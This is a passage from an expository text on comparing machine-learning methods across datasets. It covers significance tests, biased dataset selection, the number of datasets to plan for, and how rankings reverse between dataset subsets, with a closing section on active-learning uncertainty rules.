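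The Wilcoxon test has the same minimum p-value as the sign test and also gives 0.25 for A and B. Unlike the sign test, it can still reach significance when a method wins six of seven datasets, if the loss is among the two smallest gaps.

Because of this minimum, Ahmadian's p-value of 0.50 is not evidence that the two penalties are equally good. Five of the eight combinations for that scoring rule were exact ties, which left the test three observations, too few for any result to be significant. Ahmadian acknowledges this and notes that the study did not calculate in advance how many observations it needed.

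A t-test has no such minimum. Leads of 1.7, 1.8 and 1.9 points on three datasets would give p = 0.001. But that result depends on assuming that the leads are normally distributed, which can't be checked with three values, and that the next dataset will resemble these three.

### Where the datasets come from

Every calculation so far assumes that the datasets resemble a random sample from the population the claim covers. This assumption matters more than the choice between a t-test and a Wilcoxon test, because no formula can correct for a biased selection of datasets.

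Dau, Bagnall and colleagues (2018) constructed an example in *The UCR Time Series Archive*. They maintain a collection of datasets for classifying time series, such as heart recordings or hand movements. They invented a method called FQT and compared it with a standard baseline on 20 datasets from the archive. FQT had a lower error rate on all 20, and a sign test on that result would give a p-value of about two in a million.

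First Quarter Truncation (FQT) is the baseline method applied after discarding the first 25% of every series. Across all 85 datasets then in the archive, it reduced the error rate by at least one point on only 19 and lost or drew on the other 66. On one dataset, its error rate was 23 points higher than the baseline's. Dau and colleagues had picked the 20 datasets after seeing the results.

They do not accuse anyone of doing this deliberately, but when a paper tests on only some of the datasets, readers usually cannot tell whether the researchers chose them before or after seeing the scores. For a time, the archive's users had to pledge informally to test on every dataset.

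Datasets chosen honestly can still be unrepresentative. Boulesteix, Wilson and Hapfelmeier (2017), in *Towards evidence-based computational statistics*, compare a benchmark study to a clinical trial in which datasets are the patients and methods are the treatments. Doctors can usually recruit a reasonably representative group of patients because sick people seek medical help. Researchers have no general register of datasets to draw from, so they use what they can find in repositories, software packages and the supplements to published papers. Dau and colleagues admit that their own archive leans towards its founder's hobbies and towards data that someone could collect with a cheap scanner or camera.

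Researchers can write down rules for including datasets before running anything. Couronné, Probst and Boulesteix (2018) did this in *Random forest versus logistic regression*. They started with about 20,000 datasets on the public platform OpenML, kept binary ones with no missing values and no more features than examples, and removed those that caused computing failures, which left 243. Random forest, which combines many decision trees, did comparatively badly on datasets with fewer than five features, and its advantage was negligible on those with more than a hundred examples per feature. A different rule about size would have changed the average gap between the two methods, but readers can at least see which rule produced it.

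The datasets must also be independent. Two datasets drawn from the same collection of film reviews, or two versions of one dataset with different labels, are likely to favour the same method and so to carry less information than two unrelated datasets. A general claim about A and B can extend only to the population that the three datasets plausibly represent. If all three contain English film reviews, the K of 3 in the formula counts collections of English film reviews, and the claim covers only such collections.

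### Comparing more than two methods

Most papers compare several methods at once. Demšar's procedure for this became the standard one in machine learning, and it starts with the Friedman test. The analyst ranks the k methods on each of N datasets, with 1 for the best, and averages each method's ranks to get R. If the methods were equally good, every average would be close to (k + 1)/2. The test measures how far the averages stray from that:

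χ² = 12N / (k(k + 1)) × [ΣR² − k(k + 1)²/4]

Demšar applied it to four versions of the decision-tree learner on 14 datasets. Two of the versions tuned a setting called m, the smallest number of examples allowed in a leaf. Another tuned only cf, which controls pruning.

| Version | Average rank over 14 datasets |
|---|---|
| m and cf both tuned | 1.964 |
| Only m tuned | 2.000 |
| Only cf tuned | 2.893 |
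| Neither tuned | 3.143 |

Here χ² is 9.28. Demšar converts it to a less conservative statistic, F = (N − 1)χ² / (N(k − 1) − χ²), which comes to 3.69, above the threshold of 2.85. The four versions are therefore not all equally good, but the Friedman test doesn't show which ones differ.

For that the analyst needs a follow-up test, known as a post-hoc test. In the Nemenyi test, two methods differ significantly if their average ranks are at least one critical difference apart:

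CD = q × √(k(k + 1) / (6N))

The value of q rises with the number of methods because there are more pairs to compare. For four methods it is 2.569, which gives a critical difference of 1.25. The best and worst versions are only 1.18 apart, so the Nemenyi test can't show which versions differ, even though the Friedman test detects a difference among them.

Demšar then shows that the result depends on which comparisons the researcher planned. Comparing each tuned version only with the untuned one takes three comparisons instead of six. With Holm's method, both versions with a tuned m are then significantly better than the untuned one, with p-values of 0.016 and 0.019. The correction is valid only if the researcher chooses the smaller set of comparisons before seeing the results.

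With few datasets, the Nemenyi test detects only very large differences in average rank. For four methods on three datasets, the critical difference is 2.7 ranks and the largest possible difference is 3, so two methods differ significantly only if one comes first on every dataset and the other comes last on every dataset. *Unveiling Statistical Significance of Online Regression over Multiple Datasets* (Abu-Shaira and Shi, 2025) compares eight prediction methods on eight datasets, where the critical difference is 3.71 ranks. The best method had an average rank of 1.25, but its lead was significant over only three of its seven rivals.

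### Why other methods in the pool can change the verdict

Another problem with the Nemenyi test is that a method's rank depends on which other methods are in the comparison. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, ran seven classifiers on 54 datasets to see how much this matters, looking at one pair, naive Bayes and an extension of it called hidden naive Bayes.

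When the pool also contained a decision tree and a third relative of naive Bayes, the statistic for the pair was 3.06, above the significance threshold of 2.64. Replacing that third relative with a variant of the decision tree lowered the statistic to 2.46, so the difference was no longer significant, even though the accuracies of the two methods being compared had not changed. The pair differed significantly in seven of the ten possible pools made by adding two of the other five classifiers.

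A researcher can unintentionally inflate a new method's lead in average rank by adding weaker variants of it to the comparison. Suppose the table contains the new method, three such variants and an established rival. On datasets where the rival wins, the new method comes second, one rank behind. On datasets where the new method wins, its variants may also beat the rival, which then comes fifth, four ranks behind. In an artificial example, Benavoli and colleagues gave two methods ten wins each, all by 30 points. A direct test found no difference between them (p = 1), but adding three other methods made their ranks differ significantly.

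The pool of methods being compared can also hide a real difference. In a simulation with 20 datasets, a sign test detected a true gap between two methods 94% of the time, but the mean-rank test detected it about 5% of the time when the pool included three much better methods, because the critical difference grows with the number of methods.

Benavoli and colleagues recommend testing each pair directly with a Wilcoxon or sign test, then correcting for the number of pairs. For the two versions of naive Bayes, the Wilcoxon p-value is 0.0002 regardless of which other methods are in the table. The correction can be Holm's or one of the more powerful all-pairs procedures proposed by García and Herrera (2008) in *An Extension on “Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets”*. Changing the correction but keeping the mean ranks would not solve the problem, because the ranks would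 still depend on which methods are in the pool.

This advice seems right, and it makes the shortage of datasets more obvious. Four methods make six pairs, so the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/6, or 0.0083. A Wilcoxon test can't produce a p-value that low with fewer than eight datasets, even if one method wins on all of them.

### Estimating the variation between datasets

The rank tests give a yes-or-no result and discard the size of the lead. Another approach is to estimate μ and s_b directly and report the uncertainty of both estimates.

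In *Time for a Change*, Benavoli and colleagues recommend Bayesian methods because they give researchers what they usually want to know, which is how probable it is, given the results, that A is better, and that it is better by more than one point. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a description of which values are plausible before seeing the data, and updates it with the results. Their hierarchical model treats the true lead on each dataset as a draw from a common distribution, which it estimates from all the datasets together. It also accounts for the correlation between cross-validation folds.

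A simplified version for A and B needs only the three leads. With a standard vague prior, the probability is about 83% that A's mean lead is more than one point, 15% that the mean gap is within one point in either direction, and 2% that B's mean lead is more than one point. These figures are more informative than "p = 0.11, not significant", and they make A look like a sensible bet. They still depend on only three datasets and on the assumption that those are a fair sample. With so little data the prior also matters, so an analyst should check whether a different reasonable prior changes the answer.

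A mixed-effects model offers a similar analysis without priors. It is a regression in which some effects are fixed and others are random draws. For a comparison of methods it can take the form

score = method + dataset + (method × dataset) + example + noise

The dataset term represents difficulty that all methods share. The method × dataset term allows one method to do unusually well on a particular dataset, and it contains s_b. Without it, the model assumes that A's lead is the same on every dataset, and its p-values have the same fault as those from the pooled McNemar test.

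A model can easily leave that term out and still be described as controlling for datasets. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, fitted mixed-effects models with random terms for each dataset and each query to the scores of nine systems that find relevant documents for a query, on 30 datasets. This improves on a plain average, because the datasets range from 43 to 10,000 queries and from very easy to nearly impossible. The models also let each system's performance differ by type of task, but they have no random term for how a particular system does on a particular dataset.

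The scores suggest that differences between datasets matter even within one type of task. On the five question-answering datasets, which the models treat as one type, the system Qwen3 beat ReasonEmbed by 32 points on one dataset and by less than 2 on another, on a 100-point scale. Li and colleagues' p-values for differences between systems don't account for this variation, so they are good evidence about these 30 datasets but weaker evidence about others.

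### How many datasets to plan for

A researcher can estimate the number of datasets before starting. Couronné and colleagues give the usual formula for a paired test with a 5% threshold. Its result depends on the power, which is the probability of detecting a true gap of a given size. For 80% power, with SD as the standard deviation of the measured gaps and δ as the gap to detect, it is

K ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / δ²

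With the variation in the A and B example, detecting a mean gap of one point takes about 10 datasets (7.85 × 1.24). The formula assumes the standard deviation is known, but a t-test has to estimate it from the same few datasets, so 12 is a safer number. By the same formula, detecting a half-point gap takes four times as many datasets, about 39.

| Standard deviation of the gap, in points | Mean gap to detect, in points | Datasets needed |
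|---|---|---|
| 1.11 (A and B) | 1 | 10 to 12 |
| 1.11 (A and B) | 0.5 | 39 |
| 5 (Couronné and colleagues) | 2 | 50 |
| 7 (Boulesteix and colleagues) | 3 | 43 |
| 10 (Couronné and colleagues) | 5 | 32 |

Boulesteix and colleagues describe a standard deviation of 7 points in the gap between two methods as common across datasets in studies that classify patients by gene activity. Most of the comparison studies they reviewed in that field used between 2 and 11 datasets. Couronné and colleagues compared random forest with logistic regression on 243 binary datasets and found a mean gap of 2.9 points, with a similar standard deviation of 6.7.

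The standard deviation of 1.11 points for A and B may therefore be too low. It is estimated from only three datasets, so its 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 7.0 points. At 7.0 points, the researcher would need about 385 datasets to detect a one-point gap. The true number is likely to be far lower, because the gap between two variants of the same method probably varies less across datasets than the gap between random forest and logistic regression. An earlier study of similar methods on many datasets would give a better estimate than a pilot on three.

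Test sets can be much smaller than 10,000 examples. Reducing them to 1,000 raises the number of datasets the formula requires for a one-point gap from 10 to 17, but cuts the total number of test examples from 100,000 to 17,000. Even with unlimited examples per dataset, the formula requires 9 datasets. If finding and preparing another dataset takes much less work than labelling thousands of examples, the researcher should use more and smaller datasets.

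The researcher should also fix the number of datasets in advance. Adding datasets one at a time and stopping as soon as p falls below 0.05 makes a significant result more likely to arise by chance, as does testing many pairs of methods without a correction. The developers of A, who have three datasets, would need about nine more, and should choose them all before running either method on any of them.

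## How often other datasets would reverse the ranking

The variance formula gives a rough idea of how much A's average lead would change with other datasets, but for A and B it uses an s_b estimated from only three datasets. Large benchmarks, with scores for many methods on dozens of datasets, allow a more direct answer. We can divide the datasets into separate groups, rank the methods on each group, and count how many pairs of methods swap places between groups.

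Most papers use too few datasets to estimate from their own results how often other datasets would reverse the ranking. In *Towards Quantifying the Effect of Datasets for Benchmarking*, Kohli, Feurer and colleagues (2024) reviewed 27 publications on learning from tabular data and found that 63% used between two and ten datasets in their main experiments. They then tuned 11 common methods on 187 classification datasets and tracked the average ranks as they added datasets in random order. With only a few datasets, the ranks varied enough to support contradictory conclusions.

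They also sorted the datasets by age and ranked the methods on ten consecutive datasets at a time, about as many as a typical paper uses. On datasets created between 1998 and 2012, four different tree-based methods ranked first in at least one group of ten. On datasets from around 2014, a neural network ranked first.

### Running the check

In *HARENA*, Burzer, King and colleagues (2026) use a check that needs only a table of scores, with a row for each method and a column for each dataset. A reader can run it in a spreadsheet or a short script.

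1. Fill the whole table under one protocol, with the same data preparation, splits and metric for every method.
2. Drop the methods that are far behind everywhere. Burzer and colleagues kept a method only if it came within five points of the best score on at least one dataset.
3. Choose a group size k, no larger than half the number of datasets. Draw two groups of k datasets at random, with no dataset in both.
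4. Average each method's scores within each group, and rank the methods by these averages.
5. Compute Kendall's tau between the two rankings, and note whether the same method came first in both.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 about 2,000 times. Report the median tau and its spread, then try other values of k.

The agreement looks better than it is when related datasets are put in different groups. For example, the activity benchmark that Burzer and colleagues built lists phone and watch recordings from one study of 51 people as two datasets, which a cautious analyst would keep in the same group. Comparing a small group with the full benchmark that contains it also inflates the agreement, because the small group's results count on both sides.

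With only two methods, the useful number is the share of draws in which the same method wins in both groups. Running the check on A and B's own results would be uninformative, because three datasets limit k to 1 and A won on all three, so every draw would agree. If A and B resemble methods in a public benchmark, it is better to run the check there and see how often similar pairs swap order.

### Activity recognition

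Burzer and colleagues compared methods that use motion sensors to recognize activities such as walking, sitting or climbing stairs. They ran 16 neural networks and three older methods on 29 datasets, and scored every method by macro-F1 on people not included in the training data. They chose the datasets by rules that did not depend on any method's performance. All but one of the datasets have at least four activities, so the results are evidence about rankings in general more than about binary tasks.

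Eight different methods came first on at least one dataset. Dropping the two weakest methods left 17, which make 136 pairs.

| Datasets in each group | Median tau between the groups | Share of pairs that swap | Pairs swapped, out of 136 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 40% | 54 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 24% | 33 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 19% | 25 |
| 14 | 0.68 | 16% | 22 |

A ranking from one dataset predicts the ranking on another only slightly better than chance, which would swap 50% of pairs. In 5% of the single-dataset draws, tau was below −0.16, so more pairs swapped than kept their order. With five datasets per group, about one pair in four still swapped.

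Tau ignores the size of the gaps between methods' scores, so Burzer and colleagues also computed Pearson's correlation between the two groups' average scores, which reflects those gaps. This correlation rose from 0.32 with single datasets to 0.87 with groups of 14, so many of the remaining swaps probably involve methods with nearly equal scores. The best eight methods had average scores within 2.2 points of each other.

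CNN-HAR, a simple network from 2015, had the best average, 74.4%. The runner-up, Triple-Cross-Attn, averaged 74.0% but beat CNN-HAR on 15 of the 29 datasets. If a researcher compared the two on three of the 29 datasets drawn at random, Triple-Cross-Attn would win all three about 12% of the time, and CNN-HAR about 10% of the time. So more than one in five such comparisons would show a clean sweep like A's, even though the two methods have almost the same average.

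A method with a clearly lower average can still do better on individual datasets. Random forest averaged 70.0%, 4.4 points below CNN-HAR, but it beat CNN-HAR on 11 datasets and ranked first among all methods on six.

Some of these reversals are related to the number of sensor channels (separate streams of readings, such as acceleration along one axis). Random forest's average rank was 13.1 on datasets with fewer than nine channels and 6.1 on datasets with nine or more. Several networks that process readings one step at a time showed the opposite pattern. Burzer and colleagues measured how well the rankings from two datasets agreed, using Spearman's correlation, which compares positions in two rankings and usually gives higher values than tau. It averaged 0.55 to 0.58 for datasets in the same channel group and 0.41 for datasets in different groups. A reader with a many-channel dataset would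 therefore do better to use the ranking on the 16 many-channel datasets than the overall one.

The protocol probably exaggerates the disagreement a little. Burzer and colleagues trained each method with one random seed and used the same training settings on every dataset, so some swaps in ranking come from luck in training or from settings that suited one dataset better than another. Real papers usually have the same problem, though.

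### How close a benchmark comes to the ideal ranking

Agreement between the rankings from two groups of datasets gives only a cautious estimate of how close either one is to the ranking that unlimited datasets would give. *STRABLE* calls the ranking from unlimited datasets the oracle ranking and uses a simple model to estimate the distance to it.

Suppose one method is better than another by Δ points on average over the population, and the gap varies from dataset to dataset with standard deviation ν. For A and B, ν corresponds to the 1.11 points by which the three leads vary. The average gap over N independent datasets then has a standard deviation of ν/√N, and the probability that a benchmark of N datasets puts the two methods in the right order is

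p = Φ(√N × Δ/ν)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The formula assumes that the average gap follows a bell curve, which is reasonable for large N and a guess for N = 3.

The model gives the chance that a study would rank A and B in the wrong order. The first two rows use the variation in the invented table. The last row uses a variation of 5 points, one of the planning values Couronné and colleagues considered for two quite different methods.

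| True average lead | Standard deviation of the gap | 1 dataset | 3 datasets | 5 datasets | 10 datasets | 30 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1.11 points | 18% | 6% | 2% | under 1% | under 1% |
| 0.5 points | 1.11 points | 33% | 22% | 16% | 8% | 1% |
| 1 point | 5 points | 42% | 36% | 33% | 26% | 14% |

If A really leads by a point and the gap varies as little as it does in the table, three datasets are usually enough to get the order right. If the gap varies by 5 points, three datasets are not much better than chance, and even 30 would give the wrong order one time in seven.

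The same p relates agreement between two benchmarks to agreement with the oracle. A pair's expected contribution to tau is 2p − 1 when a benchmark is compared with the oracle, and (2p − 1)² when two independent benchmarks of the same size are compared with each other. Averaging over all pairs of methods gives the expected tau in each case.

Two benchmarks disagree with each other between one and two times as often as either disagrees with the oracle. If each benchmark orders a pair of methods correctly 90% of the time, each disagrees with the oracle 10% of the time, but they disagree with each other 18% of the time, because either one can be wrong. If each is correct only 55% of the time, the figures are 45% and 49.5%. The ratio between the two disagreement rates is about 1.41 when near-ties cause most of the disagreement, and *STRABLE* measured about the same ratio.

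The benchmark has 108 tables, so two non-overlapping groups of equal size can have at most 54 tables each. The rankings from two such halves agreed with a tau of about 0.86, meaning that about 7% of pairs of methods swapped order. The researchers fitted their model to groups of various sizes and extrapolated it to the full benchmark.

| Comparison | Expected tau | Share of pairs in a different order |
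|---|---|---|
| Two halves of 54 tables | 0.86 | 7% |
| Two benchmarks of 108 tables (extrapolated) | 0.90 | 5% |
| One benchmark of 27 tables against the oracle | 0.86 | 7% |
| One benchmark of 54 tables against the oracle | 0.90 | 5% |
| One benchmark of 108 tables against the oracle | 0.93 | 3.5% |

Allowing for every possible ratio between one and two, the last tau could be anywhere from 0.90 to 0.95.

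Applying the ratio of 1.41 to the activity benchmark gives a rough estimate of how far its rankings are from its own oracle. With five datasets, tau to the oracle would be about 0.66, which puts 17% of pairs in the wrong order. With 14 datasets, tau would be about 0.77, which puts 11% in the wrong order. These figures are better than those for two groups, but a ranking of 17 methods on five datasets would still have about 23 pairs in the wrong order.

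The tau of 0.93 for the 108 datasets in *STRABLE* depends on which methods are compared. The methods range from plain linear models to large pretrained networks, so many pairs are far apart and easy to order. Ranking ten variants of a single method with the same tau would take many more datasets. The estimate also treats the datasets as independent draws, although they come from 33 sources. Only 13 of the datasets are binary classification tasks, and 76 involve predicting a number.

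The model also shows why the size of a gap can mislead. The chance that other datasets would reverse a ranking depends on Δ/ν, the gap relative to its variation. *STRABLE* gives an example with two methods that trail the best one. The first trails by 0.05 and does well and badly on much the same datasets as the leader. The second trails by 0.20, but its gap varies five times as much because it does far better than the leader on some datasets and far worse on others. The leader therefore beats the second method less reliably than the first, even though the gap is four times as large.

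Identifying the best method takes fewer datasets than settling the full ranking, or at worst the same number, because it depends only on pairs that include that method. The full ranking also depends on near-ties in the middle of the table. If the hardest pair in the whole ranking has half the Δ/ν of the hardest pair involving the best method, settling the full ranking takes roughly four times as many datasets.

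### How often a subset names a different winner

Dehghani and colleagues argued in 2021 that a method has to win a "benchmark lottery" before researchers see it as superior. They found six different winners on SuperGLUE, and the 70 ways of choosing four of its eight tasks produced almost 60 different orders of the top three models.

Two other benchmarks gave similar results. On a benchmark for models that handle long inputs, the model with the best overall score did not come first on any of the five individual tasks listed. Leaving out one task at a time changed the winner in two of the four cases shown. On a collection of 19 image tasks, the average tau between the ranking of 32 models on a single task and their overall ranking was about 0.60, and for some tasks it was negative. Because the overall ranking included each of those tasks, 0.60 is, if anything, too high an estimate of agreement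 with new tasks.

These benchmarks have few tasks, and Dehghani and colleagues used existing scores, mostly from leaderboards and earlier papers. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) trained ten methods on up to 114 datasets and tuned every method themselves, using nearly a million GPU-hours. They studied offline policy learning, in which a program learns to control a robot or play a game from recordings of behaviour, without practising.

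From the 57 datasets that involve continuous movement, they drew 2,000 random subsets at each of four sizes. They counted how often a method other than the overall winner came first on both summary scores (the average of the middle half of results, and the average shortfall from the behaviour in the recordings).

| Datasets in the subset, out of 57 | Subsets with a different winner |
|---|---|
| 10 | 24.7% |
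| 12 | 23.8% |
| 15 | 20.8% |
| 20 | 15.5% |
| 25 | about 10% |

These rates are conservative. Each subset is part of the benchmark it is compared with, and a subset of 20 datasets makes up more than a third of that benchmark. A different method also had to win on both summary scores to count, so a study that reported only one score would name a different winner more often.

Omi and colleagues also searched the 8,000 subsets they had drawn for ones that favoured particular methods. ACT, the overall winner, had a clear lead in one subset of 12 datasets, Decision Transformer in one of 10, and BCQ in another of 12. These subsets are of ordinary size, since the paper that introduced Decision Transformer used 12 datasets for its continuous-control tests. A benchmark of that size can therefore favour any of the three methods, even if nobody chose its datasets unfairly.

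Random subsets are also a mild test, because each one mixes the same kinds of data. Omi and colleagues grouped the 57 datasets by how the recordings were made, for example by a person steering the robot, a scripted controller or a trained program. Rankings from different groups agreed at an average tau of about 0.17, compared with about 0.26 for random groups of the same sizes. A tau from random splits is therefore probably too optimistic for a reader whose data differ from everything in the benchmark.

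### Tuning matters more than seeds

A ranking can also reverse on the same datasets if researchers choose different hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training, such as how quickly a model adjusts to its errors. Omi and colleagues tried about 200 combinations of settings for most pairings of method and dataset. Scores varied more between settings than between random seeds in 92% of pairings, or 83% after outliers were removed.

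Tuning changed the order of the methods in one study, which compared its tuned models on 49 datasets with models that used the original code and the settings its developers recommended or had used on similar data. The method BCQ ranked above IQL with the original settings but below it after tuning. Plain imitation of the recorded behaviour, which often finished near the bottom in earlier comparisons, was around the middle after tuning, and a version that imitates only the better recordings came first on the Atari games.

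On the continuous-movement tasks, most of the improvement in scores came in the first 25 to 50 combinations of settings, but the order of the methods took longer to settle. On the Atari games, the order settled within 10 to 25 combinations, while scores kept rising. The ranking may therefore still change if a search stops when scores level off.

Seeds matter more once the search has found good settings. Within the best quarter of settings, results varied about as much between settings as between seeds. This suggests that, on a small budget, it is better to tune both methods equally first, then use the remaining runs to repeat the best settings with different seeds.

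In *Why Ranking Anomaly Detection Algorithms Isn't as Reliable as You May Think*, Klüttermann, Rutinowski and colleagues (2026) study anomaly detection, which is closer to the binary case because a test item is either normal or anomalous. Finding fraudulent payments is a typical application. They ran seven fast methods on datasets from a collection of 690 and changed one thing at a time: the datasets, the metric, the hyperparameters or the seed. Each setting used 100 randomly drawn datasets, except when they were studying the number of datasets.

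Across 1,016 settings, five of the seven methods came first more than 10% of the time. For any competitive method, trying at most eight random settings was enough to find one in which it won. A researcher who tries a few settings and reports the most flattering one could make a method look best without noticing.

To compare the causes of instability, Klüttermann and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of each method's rank across settings, then averaged it over the seven methods. The typical value was about 0.34 ranks. This matters because the average ranks of the best and worst methods, 3.37 and 4.88, were only 1.51 places apart. Hyperparameters and the choice of datasets caused far more instability than the metric, and seeds had almost no effect. Hagmann and colleagues also found that settings mattered much more than seeds in news summarisation.

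Klüttermann and colleagues drew ten random hyperparameter values for each method and did not tune them, so their figure describes what happens when researchers use more or less arbitrary settings. Tuning both methods fairly would reduce that figure. They expect modern neural methods to be more sensitive to hyperparameters than the simple ones they tested, because neural methods have more settings, which agrees with what Omi and colleagues found.

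They recommend at least 200 datasets, which cuts the instability to about 0.2 ranks. A's developers would need only about 12 to detect a one-point lead, because that comparison involves one pair of methods whose gap varies little. The larger number is for ordering seven methods whose average ranks are close together. Beyond 200, more datasets help less and less, because the instability from hyperparameters remains.

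The table comparing A and B omits how much each method was tuned. If the developers of A spent a month on A's settings and ran B with its defaults, extra datasets would only measure the resulting advantage more precisely. The 0.8-point lead on the second dataset is small enough that uneven tuning could explain all of it.

### What stays the same

Some results hold for almost any choice of datasets. In the activity benchmark, the two weakest methods, a support vector machine and a nearest-neighbour classifier, did not beat CNN-HAR on any of the 29 datasets. In anomaly detection, one of the two weakest methods came first in only one of 1,016 settings, and the other in none. Klüttermann and colleagues conclude that choosing a favourable benchmark can make a good method look like the best, but can't easily make a poor one look like the best.

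The top group of methods is also fairly stable, even when the order within it changes. Burzer and colleagues found this while investigating whether researchers had designed their methods, perhaps unintentionally, to suit the datasets on which they first reported results. There was reason to suspect this, because 13 of the 16 neural networks were first published with results on the Opportunity dataset and 11 with results on PAMAP2. For 14 of the 29 datasets, no original paper reported results.

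If the suspicion were right, each network should do better, relative to the others, on the datasets from its own paper. Burzer and colleagues compared each network with the median method on the same dataset. Eight of the 16 networks did better on their own datasets and eight did worse. When they cut the recordings into two-second rather than three-second pieces, six did better and ten did worse.

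They then ranked all 19 methods twice, once on the 15 datasets that at least one original paper had used and once on the 14 that none had. Tau between the two rankings was 0.80. Random splits of the same sizes gave a median of 0.77, so the previously used datasets were no less representative than a random selection. The eight leading methods also took the first eight places on the unused datasets.

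Most of the difference between the 0.77 here and the 0.68 for two groups of 14 comes from the two weak methods, which this comparison includes again. They add 35 pairs whose order almost never reverses. If the original 136 pairs have a tau of 0.68 and the 35 new ones have a tau close to 1, the combined figure is about 0.75. A published tau is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many very weak methods are in the table.

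The result is more reassuring about the methods than about the papers that introduced them. Burzer and colleagues retrained all the methods under one protocol, so their test could only detect designs that suit particular datasets. It could not detect whether a paper had compared its method with a weak or untuned rival, or had left out datasets on which its method lost. They also note that some developers may have used a dataset during development without reporting it, in which case the test counts it as unfamiliar.

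These results suggest that a paper with few datasets is more likely to be right if it claims "A is competitive with the best methods" than if it claims "A is better than B". The weaker claim holds as long as A stays in the leading group, and that group changes slowly. If A and B are both in the leading group, their order is among the most likely to reverse.

### Choosing a few datasets that keep the full order

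Random subsets of datasets give unstable rankings. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* tests whether a small, well-chosen set can stand in for a large benchmark. Its main experiment uses 112 time-series datasets and 35 classification methods.

The selection uses only descriptions of the datasets, never the scores of the methods in the comparison. Each dataset becomes a list of numbers that summarise, for example, the shape of its series or how well a few very simple classifiers do on it. The most successful strategies include a procedure called farthest-first:

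1. Pick the dataset whose description is farthest from the average description.
2. For each remaining dataset, find the distance to the closest one already chosen.
3. Add the dataset for which that distance is largest, and repeat until the set is big enough.

This spreads out the chosen datasets so that no two are near-duplicates. With five datasets, the best strategy's ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.95 with the ranking on all 112. That is impressive for 4% of the benchmark, but random choice also did well. Converting the paper's totals over subset sizes from 2 to 20 into averages makes the gain easier to see.

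| Field | Datasets | Methods | Average tau with the full ranking, random subsets | Average tau, best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-series classification | 112 | 35 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Language tasks | 57 | 31 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Recommender systems | 30 | 9 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

On time series, choosing datasets carefully reduced the share of swapped pairs from about 10% to 8%. On recommender systems, which suggest films or products, it made almost no difference. All of these results look better because each subset is compared with a benchmark that contains it. The paper also reports each strategy with whichever dataset description worked best, but a researcher entering a new field would have to choose a description without knowing which one works best.

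The number of datasets needed depends on how certain the researcher wants to be. On time series, the typical strategy needed five datasets for its average Spearman correlation to reach 0.90, and 11 for the lower end of the confidence interval to reach 0.90 as well. On language tasks, it needed five or six datasets to meet the first condition and 12 to meet the second. For recommender systems, the average reached 0.90 at 15 datasets, and no strategy met the stricter condition with 20 or fewer.

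A subset of datasets can largely preserve the overall order of methods without preserving which one comes first. The paper also reports mean reciprocal rank, which measures how near the top the best method is ranked, with 1 being perfect. On language tasks, it averaged 0.64 for random subsets and 0.44 for the version of farthest-first with the highest tau. A different strategy, which groups the datasets into clusters and takes the most typical one from each, scored 0.69. Mean reciprocal rank is therefore a better test of a selection strategy than tau when the main goal is to find the best method.

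A simulation in the same paper explains why the strategies work in some fields and not in others. Spreading the datasets out helps only if the differences between their descriptions are the ones that affect the methods. The simulation used 112 invented datasets and 35 invented methods, with hidden properties that determined which methods did well on which datasets. When the dataset descriptions reflected those properties, farthest-first roughly halved the average error in a method's position, from 2.1 places to 1.1. When the descriptions were dominated by unrelated noise, the error fell only from 2.2 places to 2.1.

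*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) compared 18 benchmarks and found that those whose tasks disagreed more in their rankings tended to have overall rankings that were more sensitive to trivial changes in the tasks. A set of three similar datasets can therefore give a very stable ranking that applies to little beyond data of that kind. If the developers of A add nine very different datasets to their three, they should expect s_b to rise above 1.07 points, and may need more than nine to support the broader claim.

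## Why methods that are equal on two classes differ on many

A's developers could test A and B on 12 varied binary datasets, as the earlier calculation suggests, and still know little about which is better on a task with three or more classes. Some methods make identical choices when there are two classes but can differ when there are more, and some theoretical guarantees hold only for two classes. Testing on more binary datasets cannot reveal these differences.

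### Selection rules that coincide on two classes

Active learning is a way to save on labelling. A model trained on a few labelled examples assigns probabilities to a pool of unlabelled ones, and the researcher pays people to label only those on which the model is least certain. *Frugal Algorithm Selection* (2024) gives the three usual ways to measure uncertainty. Least confidence picks the example whose most probable label has the lowest probability. Margin sampling picks the example with the smallest gap between its two most probable labels. Entropy sampling picks the example with the highest entropy, which is

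H = −Σ p log₂ p

summed over the classes. Entropy is highest when the model spreads its probability evenly over all of them.

With two labels, the probability p of the more likely label determines the probability of the other. As p falls towards 0.5, the margin, 2p − 1, shrinks and entropy rises. All three rules therefore pick the example with p closest to 0.5, so they put an example with p = 0.52 ahead of one with 0.60, and that one ahead of one with 0.90.

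With three classes the rules can disagree completely. In this example, the pool contains three items.

| Predicted probabilities | Highest probability | Gap between the top two | Entropy, in bits | Picked by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.47, 0.47, 0.06 | 0.47 | **0.00** | 1.27 | Margin |
| 0.44, 0.42, 0.14 | **0.44** | 0.02 | 1.44 | Least confidence |
| 0.46, 0.27, 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.19 | **1.54** | Entropy |

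Least confidence uses only the top probability, margin uses the top two, and entropy uses all of them, so the difference between them can grow with the number of classes. Suppose that on a ten-class task the model splits its probability 50/50 between two labels for one item, and for another gives one label 70% and divides the rest evenly among the other nine. The first item has an entropy of 1 bit and the second 1.83 bits, so entropy sampling picks the second, even though the model is 70% sure of its label. The other two rules pick the first. According to *Active Learning in Physics* (2023), the rules differ most on multiclass problems when the classes are unequal in size.

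Suppose A and B differ only in that A uses entropy and B uses margins. On binary data, if they start from the same model, they request the same labels and stay identical. If they start from different random seeds, any gap between them is due to chance. With the figures used earlier (models that disagree on 10% of 10,000 test examples, and retraining that typically moves the lead by half a point), McNemar's test would find a significant difference about 29% of the time.

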